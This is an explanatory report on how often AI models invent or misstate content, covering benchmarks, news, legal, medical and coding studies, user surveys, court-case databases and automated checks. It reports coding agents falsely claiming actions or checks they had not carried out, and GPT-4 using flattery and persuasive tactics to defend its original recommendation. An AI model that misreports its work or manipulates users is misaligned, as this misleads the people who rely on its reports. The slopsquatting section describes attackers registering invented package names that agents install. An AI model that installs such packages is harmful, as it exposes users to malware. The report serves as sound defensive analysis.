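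Outside coding, rates rose over the conversation. Each new answer builds on the earlier ones, including their mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. A user who notices a bad citation may do better starting a new conversation than asking a follow-up question. In coding, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

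The team also asked 350 short questions about obscure or made-up things. In art and research, where they could compare the two directly, models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented works than about real but little-known ones. A little-known paper leaves some trace in the training data, enough for a model to guess but not enough to get the details right. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a model's default refusal. A test that used only fictitious papers would therefore make models look more careful than they are with real, obscure ones.

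### News questions

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced the main study of news answers. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news and current affairs. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 responses, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

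Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy issues, including made-up details and outdated information.

The 45% figure counts answers with any significant issue, not only false ones. Only 20% had a major accuracy issue, so at least 25% of all answers had another significant problem but no major inaccuracy. For example, an answer can give the correct election result without naming a source. The shares for the two categories add up to 51%, which is more than 45%, so at least 6% of answers had both problems.

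None of the headline figures measures invented content alone. The toolkit published with the BBC/EBU study lists "hallucinated sources or links" separately from other faults, such as sources that are hard to access, false claims about what a source contains, refusals to answer legitimate questions and an over-confident tone. A newspaper that reported "AI hallucinates in 45% of news answers" would be using "hallucinates" even more broadly than most researchers do.

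Results also differed widely between products. EBU (2025) reported significant issues in 76% of Gemini's responses, more than double the rate of the other assistants, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The judges were journalists at organisations whose reporting the assistants summarise and which compete with the assistants for readers. They have expertise, but also a reason to be strict, especially about attribution. That incentive matters less when they report an invented quotation, which other people can check, than when they judge an attribution misleading.

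BBC/EBU reported improvements since the BBC's first study, published earlier in 2025, but warned that the results from many publishers could not be compared directly with the BBC's own. The evidence therefore suggests some progress within a single year, but it doesn't cover the models people were using in late 2026.

### Legal and medical work

In a typical legal question from HalluHard, a mechanic is on trial for assault. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the question is whether the witness can testify to this. A good answer explains the rule on hearsay and cites authority for it. Fan and colleagues took most of the legal questions from the Stanford study of legal research tools and added 50 based on past California bar exams, which a law student checked.

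Search helped least reliably in law. With search, about a third of each model's legal claims were still unsupported. The lowest rate of unsupported legal claims among the settings reported was 25.7%, for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort without search. These results don't support a lawyer's assumption that a tool is safe because it searches.

In Harvey LAB-AA, one material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero. This makes sense for legal work, where a single error can spoil a document. For example, one invented case can spoil a brief even if the other 19 cases it cites are real.

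The resulting score combines the quality of a system's sound documents with how often it hallucinates, so systems with very different hallucination rates can score the same. Suppose one system earns 90% of the marks on its sound documents, but 20% of all its documents contain a material hallucination. Its overall score is 72%. Another system that earns 75% on its sound documents and has material hallucinations in 4% of all its documents also scores 72%. A law firm would want to see the two figures separately before choosing. The score also depends on which errors the judges consider material, since an invented case and a wrong page number can both be untrue to the files.

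The head of applied research at Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, praised OpenAI's Astra model in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. He said that in early tests it spotted assumptions that lacked enough support. He gave no error rate, and a customer's endorsement in a launch post is weak evidence.

For medicine, Fan and colleagues used published guidelines, such as those from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Without search, about three-quarters or more of each model's medical claims in the table were unsupported. With search, the rates were 48.8% for GPT-5.2 and 29.2% for Opus 4.5. Many of the unsupported claims could still be medically correct. A model may give the right treatment but cite a guideline that doesn't discuss it. This is less dangerous to the patient than a wrong dose, but it still leaves a doctor unable to confirm the advice.

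HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark for clinicians' uses of AI, scores an answer against a list of criteria, so an answer that leaves out something important can lose points. OpenAI measured scores of 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for Astra. It subtracts points for long answers because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. Without that deduction, the scores were 57.2, 64.1 and 68.2, a smaller rise, so the newer models didn't gain just by writing more. The rise suggests better answers overall, but the scores can't be converted into a count of false statements or omitted warnings.

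### What OpenAI reports about its own models

The figures in this part are all self-reported by developers. They could be the most realistic, because developers can see how people use their products. In its September 2026 launch post, OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no figures for Anthropic or Google models.

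Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that the error rates changed on the day of the launch. Astra's rate began at 4.2%, fell to 2% a few hours later, and was back at 4.2% the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the set-up. The edit barely changed the gap between the models, which went from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points, but it raised the relative reduction in errors from Sol to Astra from 66% to 79%.

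A larger problem is that OpenAI barely explains what the benchmark measures. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card, the technical document published with the model, doesn't even give the number of test items.

The benchmark may measure false statements that a model makes about its own abilities, rather than errors about the world. OpenAI listed it among its alignment results, next to tests of whether the model breaks rules. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI described a "capability-hallucination" evaluation, which tests for such statements, and said that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make them in one evaluation. The benchmark's fall from 12.2% to 4.2% is also nearly threefold. If these are the same test, people who quote 4.2% as a rate of factual errors are mistaken. OpenAI doesn't confirm this, but the match is close enough to make the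 figure unsafe to use that way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and tested newer models on them. It measured how often responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the largest gains at the fastest settings. It also warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use.

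The way OpenAI chose the conversations can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models are equally good, and each consistently gets a different half of a set of hard questions wrong. If a test includes only the questions the older model failed, the newer one will answer them all correctly, although it is no better overall. If some of the flagged conversations came from users of Sol, the comparison favours Astra in this way. The selection is also biased because people can flag only the errors they notice, so such a test will seldom include unsupported claims that cite a real link.

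OpenAI also measured false reports by agents. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest behaviour, Sol misreported its work four times as often as the newer Astra, for example by claiming actions or checks it hadn't carried out. When a task needed web search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. Both comparisons used maximum reasoning effort. These are large improvements on an error that a test of factual knowledge would miss, but the ratios don't show how often Astra still makes it.

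A company's claim that a new model is much better than the last one can be true even if the new model still makes many errors on hard questions. In May 2026, OpenAI announced "significant improvements in factuality across the board" for GPT-5.5 Instant, its new default model for ChatGPT, according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the related GPT-5.5 had answered 37% of all questions wrongly on AA-Omniscience.

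### Trends by task

Errors have fallen on every test with two comparable results. The evidence is strongest for invented citations and closed-book answers. For unsupported claims, the same-test comparison is between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, both since replaced by newer models. The table shows the latest measured error rates and the direction of change for each task. "With search" figures list GPT-5.2 thinking first, then Claude Opus 4.5. Asterisks mark calculated figures. The directions for HalluHard compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 without search or thinking.

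| Task | Source | Invented content | Unsupported claims | Other wrong output | Direction since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short literature reviews | Queen and Zou | Fake citations: 55% in 2023, rare in newer models | Not counted | Not counted | Down since 2023 |
| Closed-book expert questions | Artificial Analysis | Not separated | Not applicable | All wrong answers: 31%* for Claude 4.1 Opus, 24%* for Claude Fable 5.1 | Down, until the questions changed in October 2026 |
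| Summaries of a document | Vectara | Not separated | Share of summaries that a detector flags | Omissions not counted | No single series, because the articles changed in 2025 |
| Research answers with search | Fan and colleagues | Nonexistent or wrong references: 6.4%, 7.0% | With a sound reference: 46.2%*, 22.6%* | Not counted | Down, 91.1% to 79.4% |
| Legal answers with search | Fan and colleagues | Not separated | 35.6%, 33.0%, including bad references | Not counted | Down, 52.8% to 46.4% |
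| Medical answers with search | Fan and colleagues | Not separated | 48.8%, 29.2%, including bad references | Not counted | Down, 92.8% to 72.7% |
| Code with search | Fan and colleagues | Nonexistent packages, functions or options: 15.8%, 29.0% of responses | Not applicable | Not counted | Down, 50.3% to 36.8% |
| News questions | BBC/EBU | No separate headline figure | Serious sourcing problems: 31% | Major accuracy issues, including invented details: 20% | Some improvement within 2025 |
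| Legal documents by agents | Artificial Analysis | Sets the task's score to zero if material | Not separated | Mixed into the score | No comparable series of error rates |
| Conversations that users flagged | OpenAI, self-reported | Not separated | Not separated | All factual errors | Down from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, on a selected sample |
| Agents' reports on coding work | OpenAI, self-reported | Includes false reports of actions and checks | Not separated | Other misleading statements about the work | Down fourfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra |

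## Why people who use AI daily report different error rates

The error rate a daily chatbot user reports depends on the tasks they give the system, how often it fails at each, and how often they find out. Unlike someone running a benchmark, who has every question and answer and a rule for marking them, a daily user may miss mistakes and seldom counts the ones they notice.

For each kind of task, let w be its share of the user's work, e the error rate, and d the chance that the user notices an error when there is one. The rate that the user reports is then

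R = w₁e₁d₁ + w₂e₂d₂ + …

with one term for each kind of task. Leaving out d gives the rate of errors that the user actually receives.

The table applies this, with invented inputs, to two imaginary users of the same system. The programmer runs tests that expose most coding mistakes. The researcher asks about obscure sources and rarely opens them.

| User and task | Share of tasks | Error rate | Chance of noticing | Errors per 100 tasks | Errors noticed per 100 tasks |
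|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer: code with tests | 70% | 10% | 90% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Programmer: questions about software libraries | 20% | 5% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Programmer: summaries | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Programmer, total** | | | | **8.5** | **6.9** |
| Researcher: obscure sources | 60% | 40% | 10% | 24.0 | 2.4 |
| Researcher: summaries | 30% | 5% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Researcher: editing her own prose | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
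| **Researcher, total** | | | | **25.7** | **2.8** |

The researcher receives three times as many errors as the programmer but reports fewer than half as many. Suppose a reviewer finds a bad reference in one of her drafts, and she starts opening every source. If she now notices 90% of the errors about sources, her reported rate rises from 2.8% to 22%, although the system hasn't changed.

The sum leaves out false alarms, in which a user mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one. It also holds the task shares fixed, but someone who has had a bad experience with references may stop asking for them. That person's reported error rate would then fall even though the system had not improved.

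### The task

Most regular users seem to know that the task matters. A 2025 survey cited by Duke University Libraries found that 94% of Duke students believed AI's accuracy varied significantly between subjects. In benchmark tests, Fan and colleagues also found far lower error rates for GPT-5.2 with search in coding than on research questions. Although the two tests counted different things, a programmer and a historian could accurately report different error rates for the same model.

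People also choose their tasks based on experience. In a survey on learning with AI, Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier, compared with 38% of daily users. Daily users may have learned which jobs the tools do well. Or people who kept getting bad answers may have cut back to once a week, leaving more satisfied people in the daily group. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, and under either one, daily users' tasks wouldn't be representative of what people might ask.

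### The product and its settings

Two people who say they use "ChatGPT" may be using different models, with or without search. TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* reports on a survey of developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. The survey found that 35% of developers used personal accounts instead of ones their employer had approved, rising to 52% among ChatGPT users. Colleagues may therefore have different versions and settings. A fair comparison of free and paid accounts would require asking both the same questions on the same day, which anecdotes don't involve.

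Error rates differ between products even on the same task. According to Voss, Vectara's July 2026 ranking gave GPT-5.4 a rate of 7% on summaries and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.3%, counting content that the source document didn't support. Legal research tools vary by a similar factor. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the rates for tools with retrieval at 17% to 33%, counting wrong answers and unsupported claims as well as invented cases.

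Search and reasoning settings also affect error rates, although in Fan and colleagues' tests neither helped every model on every task. When a setting does help, a user who seldom checks may barely notice. If search cut the imaginary researcher's error rate on obscure sources from 40% to 20%, she would receive 12 fewer errors per 100 tasks. If she had a 10% chance of noticing each error, her reported rate would fall by only 1.2 percentage points.

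### What the user counts

The programmer's 6.9% includes every wrong output they noticed. If a tenth of those errors were invented functions or packages, and the programmer used "hallucination" only for invented content, they would report a hallucination rate of about 0.7%.

Developers mainly complain about wrong output, the broader kind of error. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes output that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes time, and reports that the most common frustration is answers that are "almost right". A developer with that complaint could truthfully report that the tool never invents anything.

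The New York appeal *LeTennier* shows how far a user's own accuracy figure can differ from other people's judgement. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, reports that the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations and many misrepresentations. At oral argument the lawyer said that 90% of the citations were accurate. If the 23 fakes were the other 10%, the papers contained about 230 citations. The lawyer's figure could be correct as a rate per citation, though it may not account for real cases that the lawyer misdescribed. The court was unimpressed. Many of the fakes were added after the lawyer knew about the problem, and a court can't overlook inaccurate citations when it decides an appeal.

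### Knowledge of the subject

Experts should notice more errors, and experienced developers are warier of AI. The Decoder reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 20% of veteran developers "highly" distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. The software toolmaker JetBrains found a similar pattern among 28,945 developers in 2026. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that 60% of those with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more.

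Experienced programmers may notice more of AI's errors, but that is only one explanation for the gap. They also write better code, so AI's solution has to be better for them to prefer it, and they may give it harder problems. Even so, almost half of the most experienced group preferred AI's solution to their own.

People who know a lot about AI still miss its errors if they don't check the output. Axios reports that Benj Edwards, a journalist who covered AI, lost his job over AI-invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. He knew more about the technology than most readers, but to catch the errors he needed to compare the quotations with what his source had said, which takes no special expertise.

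### How much people check

Many people who don't fully trust AI output sometimes use it without checking it. In Sonar's survey, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's shared record. One reason is effort, since 38% said AI code took longer to verify than a person's. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in these results. Outside software, CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 employed Americans rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. That survey came from Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés.

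These are people's own accounts of their habits. Three studies that Axios mentioned in its May article looked at behaviour more closely, and their details are more useful than the one-line summaries circulated since.

#### Workers who skip the check

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, March 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants in total. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate. Of the other two, one claimed that the shop was open around the clock and one offered free shipping on every order, although the client's brief gave limited hours and a $50 minimum. All participants had the brief, so they could find both errors by comparing the posts with it.

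Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that basic verification was enough and that no manager would look. People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who were more complacent accepted more of the false posts. Each extra point on the complacency scale multiplied the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 1.75 and the false shipping offer by about 1.6. Complacency made no clear difference to whether people accepted the accurate posts.

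In a second experiment, 160 retail workers reviewed an AI summary that included a claim that customers liked the colour options, which none of the customer reviews had mentioned. Complacency was again linked to accepting the error, and years of retail experience made no significant difference to complacency. In a third experiment, an AI-written refund request left out the customer's report of a missing charger. Low accountability had its strongest effect on complacency when the procedure was complicated and the participant had other urgent work.

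Le and Kunz's experiments support the causal claim less strongly than experiments usually would, because their main analyses used participants' ratings of how accountable they felt rather than simply comparing the groups that received different instructions. In the first study, those groups' ratings differed by less than half a point (6.07 and 5.63), so the instruction can't have had much effect by itself. People who are careful by temperament might both feel more accountable and check more. Most participants were also imagining a job, with no real customers.

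Le and Kunz found that people check less when they don't expect to answer for the checking. This is more specific and more useful to a manager than Axios's summary, which was that nobody pays attention to the errors. In the model, d therefore depends partly on the workplace. Two equally skilled employees with the same tool could report different error rates because only one has a boss who asks how they verified the work.

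#### Consultants who challenged the model

Checking an answer by questioning the system that wrote it is a problem because the replies can contain persuasive tactics. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers followed 72 consultants, logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

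When consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. If they continued to challenge it, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. A consultant who rightly doubted an answer could end up with what seemed like more evidence for it, and would then not report an error.

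The size of the study is unclear. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 consultants in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The 72 consultants may be those who tried to validate the output. The 4,339 prompts may come from the larger group, since that would be about 18 per person, compared with 60 if they came from only 72 people. More importantly, a record of tactics doesn't show how many consultants changed their minds. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and later models may respond differently.

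Axios also describes the opposite experience, which many users will have had, where the chatbot immediately agrees that it was wrong and then makes another error. A model can defend a false claim or abandon a true one, so neither response is good evidence about whether the original answer was correct. To find out, a user has to check a source outside the conversation.

#### Medical students and AI notes

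The Yale study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), tested what happens when people see AI output after doing the work themselves. All 104 first-year medical students examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a clinical note. Software then produced a note from a recording of the encounter. Forty-seven volunteers revised their own notes with the AI note beside them. Trained senior students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

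Nine elements hardly changed, but the chief complaint, the line that records why the patient came, got worse. The number of notes that earned full marks for it fell from 21 to 16 of the 47, and the number rated unacceptable rose from three to seven. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, and a later review found that only eight of the 47 AI notes gave it in that section. This may explain the drop, since some students seem to have shortened their own line to match.

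The result could plausibly be due to chance, because ten elements were tested and this one was right at the usual 5% threshold. If the tests were independent and AI had no effect, at least one would reach that threshold about 40% of the time. The missing durations make the result more believable, but the reviewer who noticed they were missing knew that AI had written the notes, and the durations might have appeared elsewhere in the note.

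Of the 47 students, 26 agreed that the AI note "left out important details", though 31 thought it would help as a first draft. Unlike most clinicians, the students had already written down what mattered. A doctor who starts from the AI draft can compare it only with memory, so omissions should be harder to spot. Omissions and other faults are common enough to matter in practice. RT Magazine reports that when the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 such tools with 18 clinicians on recorded standard visits, the tools' notes were consistently lower in quality.

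### Errors that users fix and forget

A programmer may see a test fail, paste the error message into the AI tool and have working code 30 seconds later. The programmer might not count that as an error when asked at the end of the month how often the tool was wrong. If the programmer in the table forgot two-thirds of the coding mistakes that tests exposed, the reported rate would drop from 6.9% to 2.7%, about the same as for the researcher who rarely checks.

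The JetBrains survey suggests that many people accept fixing AI's work as part of the job. Among regular AI users, 73% said they were more productive overall. Yet 58% of developers said they needed more time to review AI's work, and 42% said the same about correcting or rewriting it. If these percentages describe the same group, at least 31% reported both higher productivity and more time spent reviewing. Some of these people might describe AI as reliable, while others might say it needs constant supervision.

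People who use coding agents never see some of the errors, because an agent can write a faulty function, run the tests, read the failure and fix the function before anyone looks. They judge the finished work, whereas someone copying code from a chatbot sees the first attempt. More than half of the employed developers who used such agents told JetBrains that they had used them for over 60% of their development tasks in the previous month.

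People probably remember the errors that caused them the most trouble. A bug that takes an afternoon to find is more memorable than 20 that a compiler caught, even though the 20 are better evidence of the error rate. None of the surveys tested this directly.

### What trust surveys measure

Stack Overflow (2025) reported that trust in AI was at an all-time low, based on a survey with more than 49,000 responses. Of the developers surveyed, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. ADTmag also gives a trust figure of 29%, down from 40%, but doesn't explain why it differs from the 33%.

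The 2026 Stack Overflow survey, with about 30,900 responses, led to conflicting headlines. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* described growing distrust. The Japanese outlet ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) reported that nearly half of respondents trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. Neither result can be compared directly with the 2025 figures, because trusting AI when you can verify its work is different from trusting its accuracy in general. Our World in Data adds that respondents aren't a random sample, since frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, and that the question about AI use changed in 2026.

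Even with a perfect sample, a survey about trust wouldn't measure the error rate. Someone who sees one error a year could honestly join the 96% who don't "fully" trust AI code, and a tool that is often wrong might get complete trust from someone who never checks its output.

People's own reports are an unreliable measure of how often AI makes errors. HCAMag's *Workers’ AI errors proving costly to employers* cites a report in which one in five white-collar workers said they had encountered misinformation, errors or misleading output from AI tools. That would be remarkably low for regular users, given measured error rates. The figure may include people who hardly use AI, and it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

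### What individual users describe

Heavy users' public accounts of AI are often about something other than accuracy, such as job satisfaction. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) contrasts two programmers. Simon Willison, who runs the open-source project Datasette, said that AI coding tools had made his job "a lot more fulfilling" because he could finish projects alone that would once have needed a small team. Marc Backes, a senior engineer at the software company Directus, found it "definitely less fulfilling" to hand AI agents the features and technical problems he used to enjoy working on himself.

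They disagree about the work, and both could have the same error rate. But Backes also said the industry now treats writing code, and even reading it, as "the old way". Programmers who stop reading code will notice fewer mistakes in it, regardless of what the tests catch.

Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, runs four to ten agents at once. "It needs a different level of thinking," he said on a podcast quoted in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026). Someone supervising ten agents can give each one much less attention than someone using one chatbot can. Buntz also reports a claim by Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, that the company's most senior engineers had not written any code by hand since December 2025. The claim indicates how much they rely on the tools, but not how much generated code they reject.

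Peter Vandermeersch, a senior journalist at the publisher Mediahuis, had a much worse experience using ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's NotebookLM for newsletters. According to the OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, Mediahuis suspended him after he admitted publishing invented quotations that he hadn't properly verified. No tests checked that work, so before anyone found the fakes, he might sincerely have reported an error rate close to zero.

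### Court cases and other public incidents

The best-known record of AI errors is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists court decisions in which a party relied on content that AI had invented, usually citations. According to the vendor Vaquill (2026), it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Voss reports 1,598 American cases by June, but that was probably the worldwide total, since Vaquill's American count for October is lower.

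Readers can calculate the list's growth rate from earlier counts by Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Haber (2026) and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | | Willison |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 | Bloomberg Government |
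| 1 March 2026 | 979 | 4.3 | Haber |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 6.0 | TinyApps |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill |

The total grew more than eightfold between late May 2025 and the start of March 2026. It has kept rising since, but additions were slightly slower between June and October than in the spring. The slowdown could be due to better models, more careful lawyers, less court activity or a backlog that Charlotin had already worked through.

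The count depends on how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, the share that contain an invented citation, and the chance that someone detects it and a court writes about it. Nobody knows the first number, so the count doesn't give an error rate. If the number of filings tripled, the share with invented citations halved and the chance of detection doubled, the count would triple even though the tools and their users had become twice as reliable.

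Detection has probably improved. Opposing lawyers and judges now know what to look for, and Charlotin offers an automated reference checker. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. But some incidents never produce a decision. An analyst at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) left out a case in which judges had questioned a lawyer about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

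The database also favours errors that an opponent can prove. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* sorts entries by the kind of hallucination, and its entry for the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten items of fabricated case law. It is easy to show that a case doesn't exist, but a brief that omits the most important precedent, or draws a weak conclusion from a real one, may lose without entering the database. The same bias affects incidents in publishing. Axios mentions that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth. Each speaker could deny having said the words, while a badly balanced chapter would have been a matter of opinion.

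Such incidents show that invented content still reaches courts and readers, and that professionals sometimes miss it. Measuring how often this happens would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained, much as Topaz's team did with scientific papers.

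## Checks that look up a record or run the output

Many of the errors that users miss are easy to find once somebody looks for them, and software can look for some of them even when the user is in a hurry. Some automated checks search for a record, such as the paper that an answer cites. Others run the output, such as a program or a sum, and report what happens. Because these checks don't interpret what a text means, they are inexpensive enough to run on every output, but they also pass errors that a careful reader would notice.

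### Papers, court cases and quotations

To check a citation, the tool described in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a small language model to split the reference into title, authors, venue and year. The tool then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest matches and scores how well each field agrees. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a similar tool that searches three indexes and returns a validated citation for the user's bibliography.

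This kind of check catches an invented title because nothing in the index resembles it. *CiteAnchor* (2026) points out that models also mix right and wrong details of real papers, so comparing the other fields matters too. But a researcher who mistypes a co-author's name produces the same mismatch, so the check can show that a reference is faulty but not that AI wrote it.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five checking tools on documents that contained hallucinated citations. The tools gave useful warnings in many cases, but they sometimes misread the reference, relied on incomplete records, searched databases with gaps or gave inconsistent results. A real thesis or government report may not appear in any index. If a tool fails to find 2% of real references, a paper with 50 real ones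 will get one false flag on average. This is a good reason to have people review flagged references. According to *CiteAnchor*, two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, did so in 2026 after running automated reference checks.

American court cases suit this method well because a citation gives the volume and page where the decision appears. Software can compare the case on that page with the one named in the brief, which exposes an invented case even when its citation has the volume and page number of a real one. Unpublished decisions are harder to check because a free database may not include them.

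Software can check a quotation by searching the source for the quoted words. This catches invented wording, but only if the software has the source. For an interview, the source may be a recording that only the reporter has. The search also doesn't detect misleading quotations that use the source's exact words. For example, "the drug is effective" would pass if the source said "We found no evidence that the drug is effective".

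Looking up scientific references has the same weakness, because a real paper passes even if it doesn't support the claim the model attaches to it. In Fan and colleagues' tests on research questions, a perfect lookup could have caught at most 37% of GPT-5.2's failed claims when the model had no web search, and at most 12% when it did. The share was lower with search because search had already removed most of the bad references. As models get better at citing real papers, checking that papers exist will catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

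### Invented software packages

Programmers download ready-made code, called packages, from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model suggests installing a package, a check can look up the name in the registry, whose response shows whether the package exists.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) used this method in *We Have a Package for You!* to measure how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks a language model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so the team also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. They then compared the answers with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

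Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% named a package that wasn't on the lists. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The team also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%, so asking again is a poor way to check a package name.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package references were to invented names. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study, had a rate of 3.59%, so commercial models had improved little on this measure. Queen and Zou found a much larger improvement for fake citations. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, far below the open models' average in 2024, although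 the earlier group included much smaller models. Small models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named.

The comparison with 2024 is rough. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen's team got most of theirs by asking the models. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. None of the five models was its maker's strongest by late 2026.

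Churilov's own corrections show that a lookup can easily raise false alarms. Some Python packages have different names for installation and for use in code, so a programmer installs "Pillow" but writes "import PIL". Earlier versions of the paper counted many correct import lines as invented packages and relied on old lists that lacked newer packages. Version 4, from November 2026, queried each registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The number of invented references for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 to 1,098, mostly because 189 of them were the import names of real packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* found a similar problem with modules that come with Python and need no installation. Counting those as invented would have raised its rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

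### When someone registers the invented name

An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they make up, and publish malicious software under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A programmer whose model later suggests one of those names may install the attacker's package, and looking up the name first would only confirm that the package exists.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering one such name, "react-codeshift", on npm on 14 January 2026, before an attacker did. No such package had ever existed, and the name seems to be a blend of two real ones, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod". By then 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub contained instructions for AI agents to install it, and his empty package began to receive downloads. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je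 vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports an earlier experiment that drew more downloads. The researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models often gave in place of the real one, and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

People still rarely register invented names. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, before the registries removed it. A lookup would still catch about 99% of the invented names in that set. But installing a package that doesn't exist fails anyway and does no harm, so the names that could be dangerous are the few that a lookup passes.

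The lookup can also mislead without an attack. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked four package names that researchers had listed as typical inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012, and the one the user needs is "tabula-py".

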